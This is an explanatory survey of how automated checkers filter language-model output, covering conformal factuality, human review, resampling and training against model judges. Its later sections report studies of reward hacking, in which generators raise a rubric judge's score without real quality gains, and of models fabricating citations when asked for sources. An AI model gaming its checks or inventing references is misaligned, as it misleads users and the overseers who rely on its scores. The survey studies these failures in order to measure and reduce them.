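Model-based checkers are often badly overconfident. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models judging whether documents were relevant averaged above 95% confidence in both their right and wrong yes-or-no verdicts. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) report in *VERDI* that a judge's token probabilities can rise above 0.999 when it writes its verdict in a structured format. Three Qwen3.5 models tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

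A developer can correct some of a checker's miscalibration by labelling a sample of outputs and replacing each score with the error rate observed at that score. If 20% of the outputs scored at a 5% chance of error are wrong, that score becomes 20%. This can't help if right and wrong outputs get the same scores. The correction also has to be repeated for new kinds of output, because a checker that is overconfident about news may be underconfident about contracts.

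### Releasing only some outputs

Lowering the limit usually reduces the error rate among released outputs, which researchers call "risk", but it also reduces the share of outputs released, which they call "coverage". According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), work on this trade-off goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow.

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe 1,000 outputs from a system in which a correct output is worth 1 and a wrong one costs 9:

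| Release if the chance of error is below | Released | Wrong among those released | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | −200 |
| 30% | 900 | 54 (6%) | 360 |
| 10% | 700 | 14 (2%) | 560 |
| 3% | 400 | 4 (1%) | 360 |

The 10% limit applies to each output, so the error rate among released outputs is lower, at 2%. A developer who instead aimed for an overall error rate below 10% might choose the 30% limit, which gives 6%. That would release another 200 outputs, 40 of them wrong, and reduce the total value by 200.

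The better a filter's scores separate correct output from incorrect, the more it can release. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With its error rate limited to 10%, Qwen-7B could answer only 0.9% of the questions when its answers were ranked by average token probability, but 46% when they were ranked by a self-check. The self-check helped much less on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With 80% of questions answered, it cut the error rate from 44% to 40%, and a different probability score did better still. On summaries, the VeriGray filter described earlier kept unfaithful sentences below 4% while releasing over 60% of sentences.

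### Conformal factuality

A cut-off that worked on a small test sample may have done so by luck. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose one that comes with a stated probability of success:

1. A model answers a set of prompts, such as requests for short biographies, and splits each answer into claims.
2. A checker scores each claim. In the main version, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same prompt and counts how many of them contain the claim.
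3. People label every claim as correct or incorrect.
4. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that removes all the incorrect claims. If four claims score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the third is wrong, the cut-off has to be just above 0.6. The correct claim at 0.4 is lost too.
5. The developer sorts these cut-offs from lowest to highest. With n labelled answers and a target probability of 1 − α, the filter uses the cut-off in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 49 answers and a target of 80%, that is the 40th.
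6. The filter removes every claim in a new answer that scores below this cut-off, and a model joins the remaining claims into a text.

A new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, though nobody knows what it is. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the 49 labelled ones, its safe cut-off is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 50th among all 50. It therefore has a 40 in 50 chance of being no higher than the chosen cut-off, in which case every claim left after filtering is correct. This argument works even if the scores are poor, but the filter then has to remove more correct claims.

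Before filtering, fewer than a third of GPT-4's biographies were free of incorrect claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% and removed around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims.

The guarantee requires that new prompts and answers resemble the labelled ones, and that joining the claims doesn't change them. It also holds only on average over prompts. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that filtered biographies of obscure people contained errors more often than the stated probability allowed. They adjusted the method so that the probability also holds within chosen groups, such as people with few Wikipedia readers. The filter then removes more claims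 about those people.

Strict targets can remove most of an answer. When Cherian and colleagues required a 90% chance that GPT-3.5's filtered medical answers contained no errors, the filter kept only 24% of the claims on average, or 39% with better scores. They also tried keeping at least 70% of the claims in most answers and reporting the resulting probability. For a question about shingles vaccines, a 90% target removed nearly everything, while a 63% target kept almost the whole answer. A 63% chance that medical advice contains no errors may well be too low to justify releasing it, but the developer can see the number and decide.

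### The guarantee depends on the labels

Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee holds for any definition of correctness, whether the labels come from experts, crowdworkers or an automated fact-checker. In their experiments, they labelled claims as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted subjective claims as correct, so a claim like "Sales fell sharply" could pass. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label medical claims by comparing them with reference answers, many of which a model had written. Their 90% is therefore the chance that GPT-3.5 would find no unsupported claim, and a doctor might judge the claims differently.

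Suppose a developer counts grey claims as correct and sets a 90% target. Of every 100 filtered answers, 90 contain no plainly wrong claims, but 30 of those 90 contain a grey claim. A reader who rejects grey claims would accept only 60 of the 100. The developer could relabel the examples under the stricter definition and reach 90% again, but the filter would remove more text.

Correctness can also depend on where a claim appears. For example, a writer can normally state as fact that √2 is irrational, but can't assume it in a proof of that claim (*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, 2025).

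### When the data change

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when new answers differ from the labelled ones. They set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers by the small model Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers could then fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems and when the target was strict. A developer who upgrades the generator should therefore label new examples and recalculate the cut-off.

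The researchers also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and factuality dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the labelled examples restored factuality to the target, but the filter then returned many more empty answers. Under the usual scoring, an empty answer counts as fully factual because it contains no errors, so a developer could reach a 95% target by deleting everything. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many answers are non-empty and how many still contain enough information to answer the question.

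Some newer methods try to keep more of the output. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new prompts. This brought results closer to the target on multiple-choice questions. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) makes a doubtful claim vaguer instead of deleting it, for example by changing "opened in October 1962" to "opened in the 1960s". *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) favours whole answers whose claims all score well, and reports more useful text at the same target than deleting claims afterwards.

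### What human review is worth

Besides releasing or dropping an output, a developer can pay a person to check it. Suppose a correct output is worth $1, a wrong one costs $9, and a review costs 45 cents. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the developer should release outputs with an error chance below 5%, send those between 5% and 55% for review, and drop the rest. If the reviewer catches only half of the wrong outputs, review is never better than the better of the other two options, even if the reviewer approves every correct output.

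*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured what human reviewers add to AI checking. An AI checker, separate from Google's Gemini, searched the web and judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was accurate. It judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed. That confidence was fairly well calibrated.

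| Who gave the verdict | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| The checker | 87.7% |
| People on the 280 least certain sentences, the checker on the rest | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the checker's evidence | 91.3% |

Human review helped because people were right on 71% of the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest, while the checker was right on 61%. But roughly 125 of the checker's 236 or so mistakes were on higher-confidence sentences that no reviewer saw, so even perfect reviewers would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Sending the remaining sentences to the same people would have lowered accuracy, because they were right on about 82% of those and the checker on about 92%.

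The improvement from 87.7% to 91.3% also took roughly 100 hours of reviewers' time, or about an hour and a half for each extra correct verdict. Reviewers who saw the evidence made about 15 judgements an hour, and each of the 280 sentences needed five or six.

Routing worked less well in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Jain co-wrote with a different group. It used questions on subjects including science, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, and sending doubtful questions to people raised this to 69.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. The participants weren't experts, and experts might have helped much more on the science questions.

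### Whether the checker's verdict sways reviewers

Jain and colleagues also varied what reviewers saw. When the checker was wrong, reviewers without help judged 61.5% of sentences correctly. Seeing only its search results and quoted evidence made little difference (64.0%), but seeing its reasoning and verdict made them significantly less accurate. When the checker was right, the evidence raised their accuracy from 71% to 79%, and adding the reasoning and verdict raised it to about 85%. Overall, accuracy clearly improved only when reviewers saw the evidence without the reasoning and verdict.

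In a later round, when reviewers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them everything, including the checker's confidence, made them less accurate than they were when working alone. A developer should therefore repeat such a test after a few months.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar effect when people checked AI answers against a PDF. Model-written explanations made them rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. Showing people retrieved passages was a good compromise between speed and accuracy for simple questions, though the full document may work better for complex ones.

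Less evidence exists on whether reviewers catch errors in outputs that a checker has passed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes studies from aviation and similar work in which people overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag. Those systems didn't use AI, but a "passed" label on a summary could plausibly have the same effect. Mixing some passed outputs into the review queue and hiding the checker's verdicts from reviewers is safer.

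### Sending grey cases to people

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a filter that searches the web when its judge is uncertain, and sends the case to a person if the judge is still uncertain afterwards. Searching first makes sense for checking the year a factory opened, because a search may settle it, but no search will settle whether a 4% fall is "sharp".

If the filter marks that sentence only "54% confident", the reviewer has to work out what the problem is and will probably use their own reading of "sharply". The filter should show the 4% figure and explain that "sharply" fits if any unusual fall counts, but not if the fall must be at least 10%. The reviewer can then choose a reading and add it to the criterion, so later cases don't need review. Models are unreliable at deciding which criteria need judgement, as the study of regulatory rules found, so a person should also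 check some of the cases the filter treats as clear.

Showing reviewers both sides may not help. In one condition tested by Jain and colleagues, reviewers who saw one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate did no better than reviewers working alone. But evidence could establish whether those sentences were accurate, so the result may not apply when both readings are reasonable.

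If nobody is available to decide, the output can avoid the disputed wording or state the uncertainty. For example, "Sales fell 4%" gives the figure without the disputed word, and "a study at one hospital found" shows how limited the evidence is. Such limits should be in the sentence itself because readers may not open the source. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

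### Error rates in deployed products

Independent tests of products that search the web and cite sources still find many errors. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Fortune (2025) reported that the tools answered over 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. These products have changed a lot since then.

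Newer results vary widely with the task. In February 2026, the research institute Stanford HAI asked six chatbots about same-day news. Many got over 90% of multiple-choice questions right, but they did much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes an August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard in which chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

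Reported error rates also depend on what counts as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers Forum AI's study of four chatbots. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed when bias and choice of sources also counted. ASIS International summarises a study by European broadcasters in which 45% of answers about the news had a significant problem and 81% had a problem of some kind.

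None of these tests measures a filter on its own. Outsiders see only the answers that a product releases, so a 10% error rate could come from a weak generator with a good filter or from a better generator with a filter that did nothing. Companies could show which is the case by publishing error rates before and after filtering, and the share of answers they held back. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) quotes a critic, Bader, who says that Google disputed an outside study of its search summaries without publishing comprehensive, independently verified accuracy figures of its own.

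## Filtering many samples and training against the filter

A developer can sample from the generator until an output passes the checker, or train the generator on the checker's verdicts. Both methods can improve the output a lot, but they also make the checker's mistakes matter more. Repeated sampling gives wrong outputs more chances to pass, and training makes the generator more likely to produce whatever passes, including errors that the checker misses.

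### Drawing until one passes

Suppose a share p of a generator's answers to a question is correct. The checker passes a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so f is one minus the detection rate. On each attempt, the chance of a correct answer that passes is pt, and the chance of a wrong answer that passes is (1 − p)f. If the developer releases the first answer that passes, the chance that it is correct is

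accuracy = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, because more attempts make it more likely that some answer passes but don't make a passing answer more likely to be right. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a passing answer is right 79% of the time if the generator is right 30% of the time, and 32% of the time if the generator is right 5% of the time.

Over a set of questions, extra attempts can even lower accuracy. Suppose the same checker filters answers to 1,000 questions. The generator is right 30% of the time on the easier half and 5% of the time on the harder half, and it stops working on a question once an answer passes:

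| Attempts | Easier questions with a first accepted answer | Harder questions with a first accepted answer | Correct among these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 70 | 66% |
| 2 to 5 | 267 | 195 | 59% |
| 6 to 20 | 62 | 211 | 43% |

Easier questions get passing answers first, so later attempts mostly add answers to harder questions, where a passing answer is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, attempts 6 to 20 make the overall result worse, even ignoring the compute they use.

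### The 2024 study of code

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short programming tasks. They used each task's original tests, which covered few cases, as the checker, and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were really correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also cut off the numbers' decimals, but it passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers.

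Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong when a weaker model had written them. For several weaker models, even the programs that passed were less accurate than GPT-4o's first attempts, so those models couldn't match GPT-4o no matter how many programs they wrote.

The researchers then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that passed a penalty between 0 and 8. The best number of attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was at most five for all four models in the main comparison, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong programs rose more slowly with extra attempts, so the best number could be much higher when the penalty was low. They couldn't explain this difference.

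Some of the errors were arguably grey cases. For example, one task didn't make clear what a program should do with an empty list. Some programs raised an error and failed the larger test set, which expected an empty list back.

### What later work adds

Iyengar (2026) found in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that stronger models' wrong programs were more likely to pass the same kind of limited tests. The rate rose from 1.5% for the old model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the 2024 study, but that study measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, which was lower for stronger models. The two findings can both be true because stronger models also write more correct programs. Suppose the tests pass every correct program. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. That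 share falls to about 3% for a strong model that is right 90% of the time, even if 31% of its wrong programs pass.

If the checker returns a score, the developer can move the limit by raising the pass mark. Suppose a stricter mark passes only 45% of correct answers but just 1% of wrong ones. For the generator that is right 5% of the time, accuracy rises from 32% to 70%, and the average number of attempts per accepted answer rises from 7 to 31. False alarms therefore matter less when the generator can easily try again.

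A developer can draw n answers and release the one with the highest score instead of setting a pass mark. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proved that, as n grows, this approaches the same accuracy as an increasingly strict pass mark. That final accuracy depends on how well the checker separates right from wrong answers among its highest scores. A test with few samples gives little information about those scores, so two checkers can look equally good in such a test but differ widely in accuracy when many samples are drawn.

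Iyengar found that choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many checkers gave 86% to 93% accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with about 81% when judges only accepted or rejected answers. But on difficult science questions, the same method gave about 43%, which was worse than asking one randomly chosen judge (46% to 49%).

Asking more judges to vote raises the limit only if it raises the ratio of t to f. On the mathematics problems, taking nine votes instead of one raised t from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised f from 50.7% to 53.4%, because many wrong answers fooled most of the judges. Accuracy barely changed. On the science questions, voting lowered f and raised accuracy by as much as 4.8 percentage points.

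The best pass mark also depends on the number of attempts. When a coding agent had one attempt at each software fault, filtering its fixes with a model lowered the share of faults it fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct fixes and the agent couldn't try again. This measure doesn't count the benefit of stopping bad fixes, which would matter to most developers. By the same measure, the best pass mark was lenient for two attempts and stricter for four or more. Iyengar's method chooses such settings from a small labelled sample, and its best versions came within 0.7 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight.

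Improving the checker also helps. Kwok and colleagues report that using finer scores and splitting up the criteria led to better choices among several attempts. But the developer has to measure the improvement with something other than the checker. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between automatic and manual marking at every number of samples tested, and more undetected errors on harder problem sets.

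The problem can grow if a system keeps accepted results and builds on them. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI-driven discovery, points out that new valid results become rarer as the system finds the easier ones. In the formula above, p falls while f stays the same, so errors can eventually outnumber real discoveries among the new results.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Training on a checker's scores works a little like choosing the best of many samples, except that the generator itself changes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model judge's score as a sum:

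score = true quality + bias + noise

The filter might be biased toward long or flattering answers. Random errors in its scores tend to average out over many training examples, but bias doesn't, so the generator can raise its score by writing either better answers or longer ones. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for raising a score in ways that don't serve the real goal.

The standard early study is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one scoring model, the "gold" model, to represent true quality, and optimised generators against a less accurate proxy. The proxy score could keep rising after the gold score had started to fall. For reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding high-scoring outputs, the gold score followed

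R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far training has moved the generator from its starting point, and α and β depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. If α is 2 and β is 1, for example, quality peaks at a distance of about 2.7 and is back where it started at about 7.4. Penalising the generator for moving away didn't measurably improve the gold score it reached at a given distance.

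*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate scoring model. More labels can delay the problem, but slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), achievable quality grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of labelled comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is how far the generator may move, measured as roughly the square of d. Once K exceeds log M, moving further doesn't help. Doubling the useful K then means squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

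### Training on a rubric judge

Training on an imperfect checker's verdicts can still improve a generator a lot. In the 2025 paper, Dorner and colleagues also proved that as the penalty for moving away from the starting point shrinks to zero, ideal training on these verdicts approaches the same mix of outputs as sampling until an output passes. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, such training could therefore raise a generator's accuracy from 30% to 79%. Training on imperfect verdicts can also work in practice, as it did for the small Llama model in Pan and colleagues' study of self-checks.

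But f may not stay at 0.1. If training makes the generator favour the kinds of errors that pass, the checker will miss a growing share of errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in medicine and science, where many questions have no answer key. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as facts that a good answer should mention. A model judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share it met.

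They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately with a weak judge and a strong one. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but played no part in the training. These are the medical results:

| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on individual criteria before training | 83% | 92% |
| Newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
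| Best score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | 0.293, partway through training | 0.316, at the end |

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off, and on HealthBench the generator later lost a quarter of its gains. With the strong judge, the generator was still improving when training ended, although that judge also made mistakes.

The rubric itself was a second problem, which the strong judge didn't solve. The panel models preferred the trained generator's medical answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original generator's answers on 78% when they judged overall quality without it. They rated the trained generator's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults.

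HealthBench can't show which of the two preferences is right, because its rubrics also mostly reward answers for what they include. Some people might prefer a longer and more complete answer, but few would accept more factual errors in exchange. The evidence is limited because all the graders were models and the researchers trained only one generator in each setting.

Rubric training doesn't always have this result. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a system that retrieves documents to answer questions, using a rubric based on expert advice. Two judges from different model families scored the final answers without seeing the rubric. Adding the rubric to the reward raised average answer quality from 0.743 to 0.755 in one setting and from 0.753 to 0.762 in another. These gains are small, but satisfying the rubric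 alone couldn't have produced them.

A developer can check the training judge during training by comparing its grades with those of a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded the generator's answers to unfamiliar questions every 20 training steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. It tracked the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected. If that share grows while the stronger judge's score stalls, the developer should probably stop training or fix the training judge. The comparison won't reveal errors that both judges make or faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

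### Does training encourage fabricated references?

Rewarding a generator for citing sources could encourage it to invent them if nobody checks whether they exist. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, using publicly preregistered hypotheses and analysis, and concluded "possibly, but not proven".

It compared 12 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. The base versions had only learned to predict text. The later versions had also trained on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and in some cases with reinforcement learning. Each version answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine, under four different prompts. Some questions called for well-known sources, some for obscure real ones, and some for sources that didn't exist.

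Asking the later versions for citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised it only to 45%, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. For the base versions, asking for citations lowered the share from 9% to under 1%, mainly because they mostly stopped citing anything. When Naboulsi added three more models, one base model fabricated more when asked for citations, but the rise in the later versions remained.

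Naboulsi also trained a simple program to predict which answers came from later versions, using only surface features such as the number of citations. It picked the later version's answer 86% of the time on models left out of its training data, but this tendency almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward that counted citations without checking them would therefore give higher scores to the models that fabricate more, but mostly because they cite more.

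Other results fit the reward explanation less well. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise fastest on questions about obscure real sources, where a model would be most likely to invent one, but it didn't. Most of the rise had also appeared by the end of training on example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources they couldn't recall. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes.

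The study also shows why a database lookup alone would make a poor reward. Naboulsi labelled 50 citations without seeing the automated verdicts, and the lookup matched only 46% of those labels. Since 44 of the citations were real, at least 21 of the 27 disagreements were about real works. The lookup couldn't distinguish a work that didn't exist from one its databases lacked. A generator trained to pass it might learn to avoid obscure sources, even when they were the best ones for a claim.

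Adding a model judge that could search the web raised agreement to 96%, but a checker that called every citation real would have scored 88%. A second, harder sample of 150 citations had more fabrications. On that sample, the lookup and judge together reached an estimated accuracy of 72%, compared with 55% for calling everything real. They caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations they flagged were fabricated. Naboulsi was the only person who labelled either sample, so we can't tell from the study how often people would agree.

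### How training settles grey cases

If a criterion is unclear, a generator trained on a judge's verdicts learns the judge's interpretation of it. Suppose nobody has defined "sharp", and a summary generator calls a 4% fall in sales "sharp" in 40% of its summaries and gives only the figure in the rest. The judge passes 95% of the summaries with the word and 80% of those without it, perhaps because describing the trend is a criterion in its rubric.

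If the developer retrains the generator to match the summaries that pass, the share that use the word "sharp" rises to 44%. If the judge's pass rates for summaries with and without the word don't change, ten such rounds raise the share to 79%. The overall pass rate rises from 86% to 92%, which looks like an improvement, but an editor who thinks "sharp" requires a fall of at least 10% would find the summaries much worse.

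Repeated sampling has a similar effect without changing the generator. If the judge rejects the plain version, the generator produces another, which may use the word "sharp". The user sees only the version that passed and can't tell that the judge rejected a plainer one.

Mahmoud and colleagues recorded both plain errors and cases that may be grey. Of about 53,000 criteria that the training judges wrongly credited, 36% were only partly met. Those are plain errors, because the instructions required an answer to meet every part of a criterion. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer left unstated, such as a claim it only implied or a reason it didn't give. All three panel models rejected these, but a doctor might reasonably accept an implied warning if the rubric doesn't specify whether one counts. In the remaining 29%, the answer mentioned a related idea or the general topic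 instead of the specific point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. A stronger judge would therefore reduce the plain errors, but the developer would have to supply a rule about implied statements.

The same applies to references. Naboulsi counted a real title with another paper's authors as fabricated, but a real work with the wrong year as real, so rewarding a generator under that rule would not train it to get the year right. Rewarding it under ICML's rule, which excuses swapped author lists, would not train it to get the authors right.

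A developer should therefore settle such questions of interpretation before training. The developer should also have people label a new sample after training, because the generator may then produce unclear cases that were rare or absent before.
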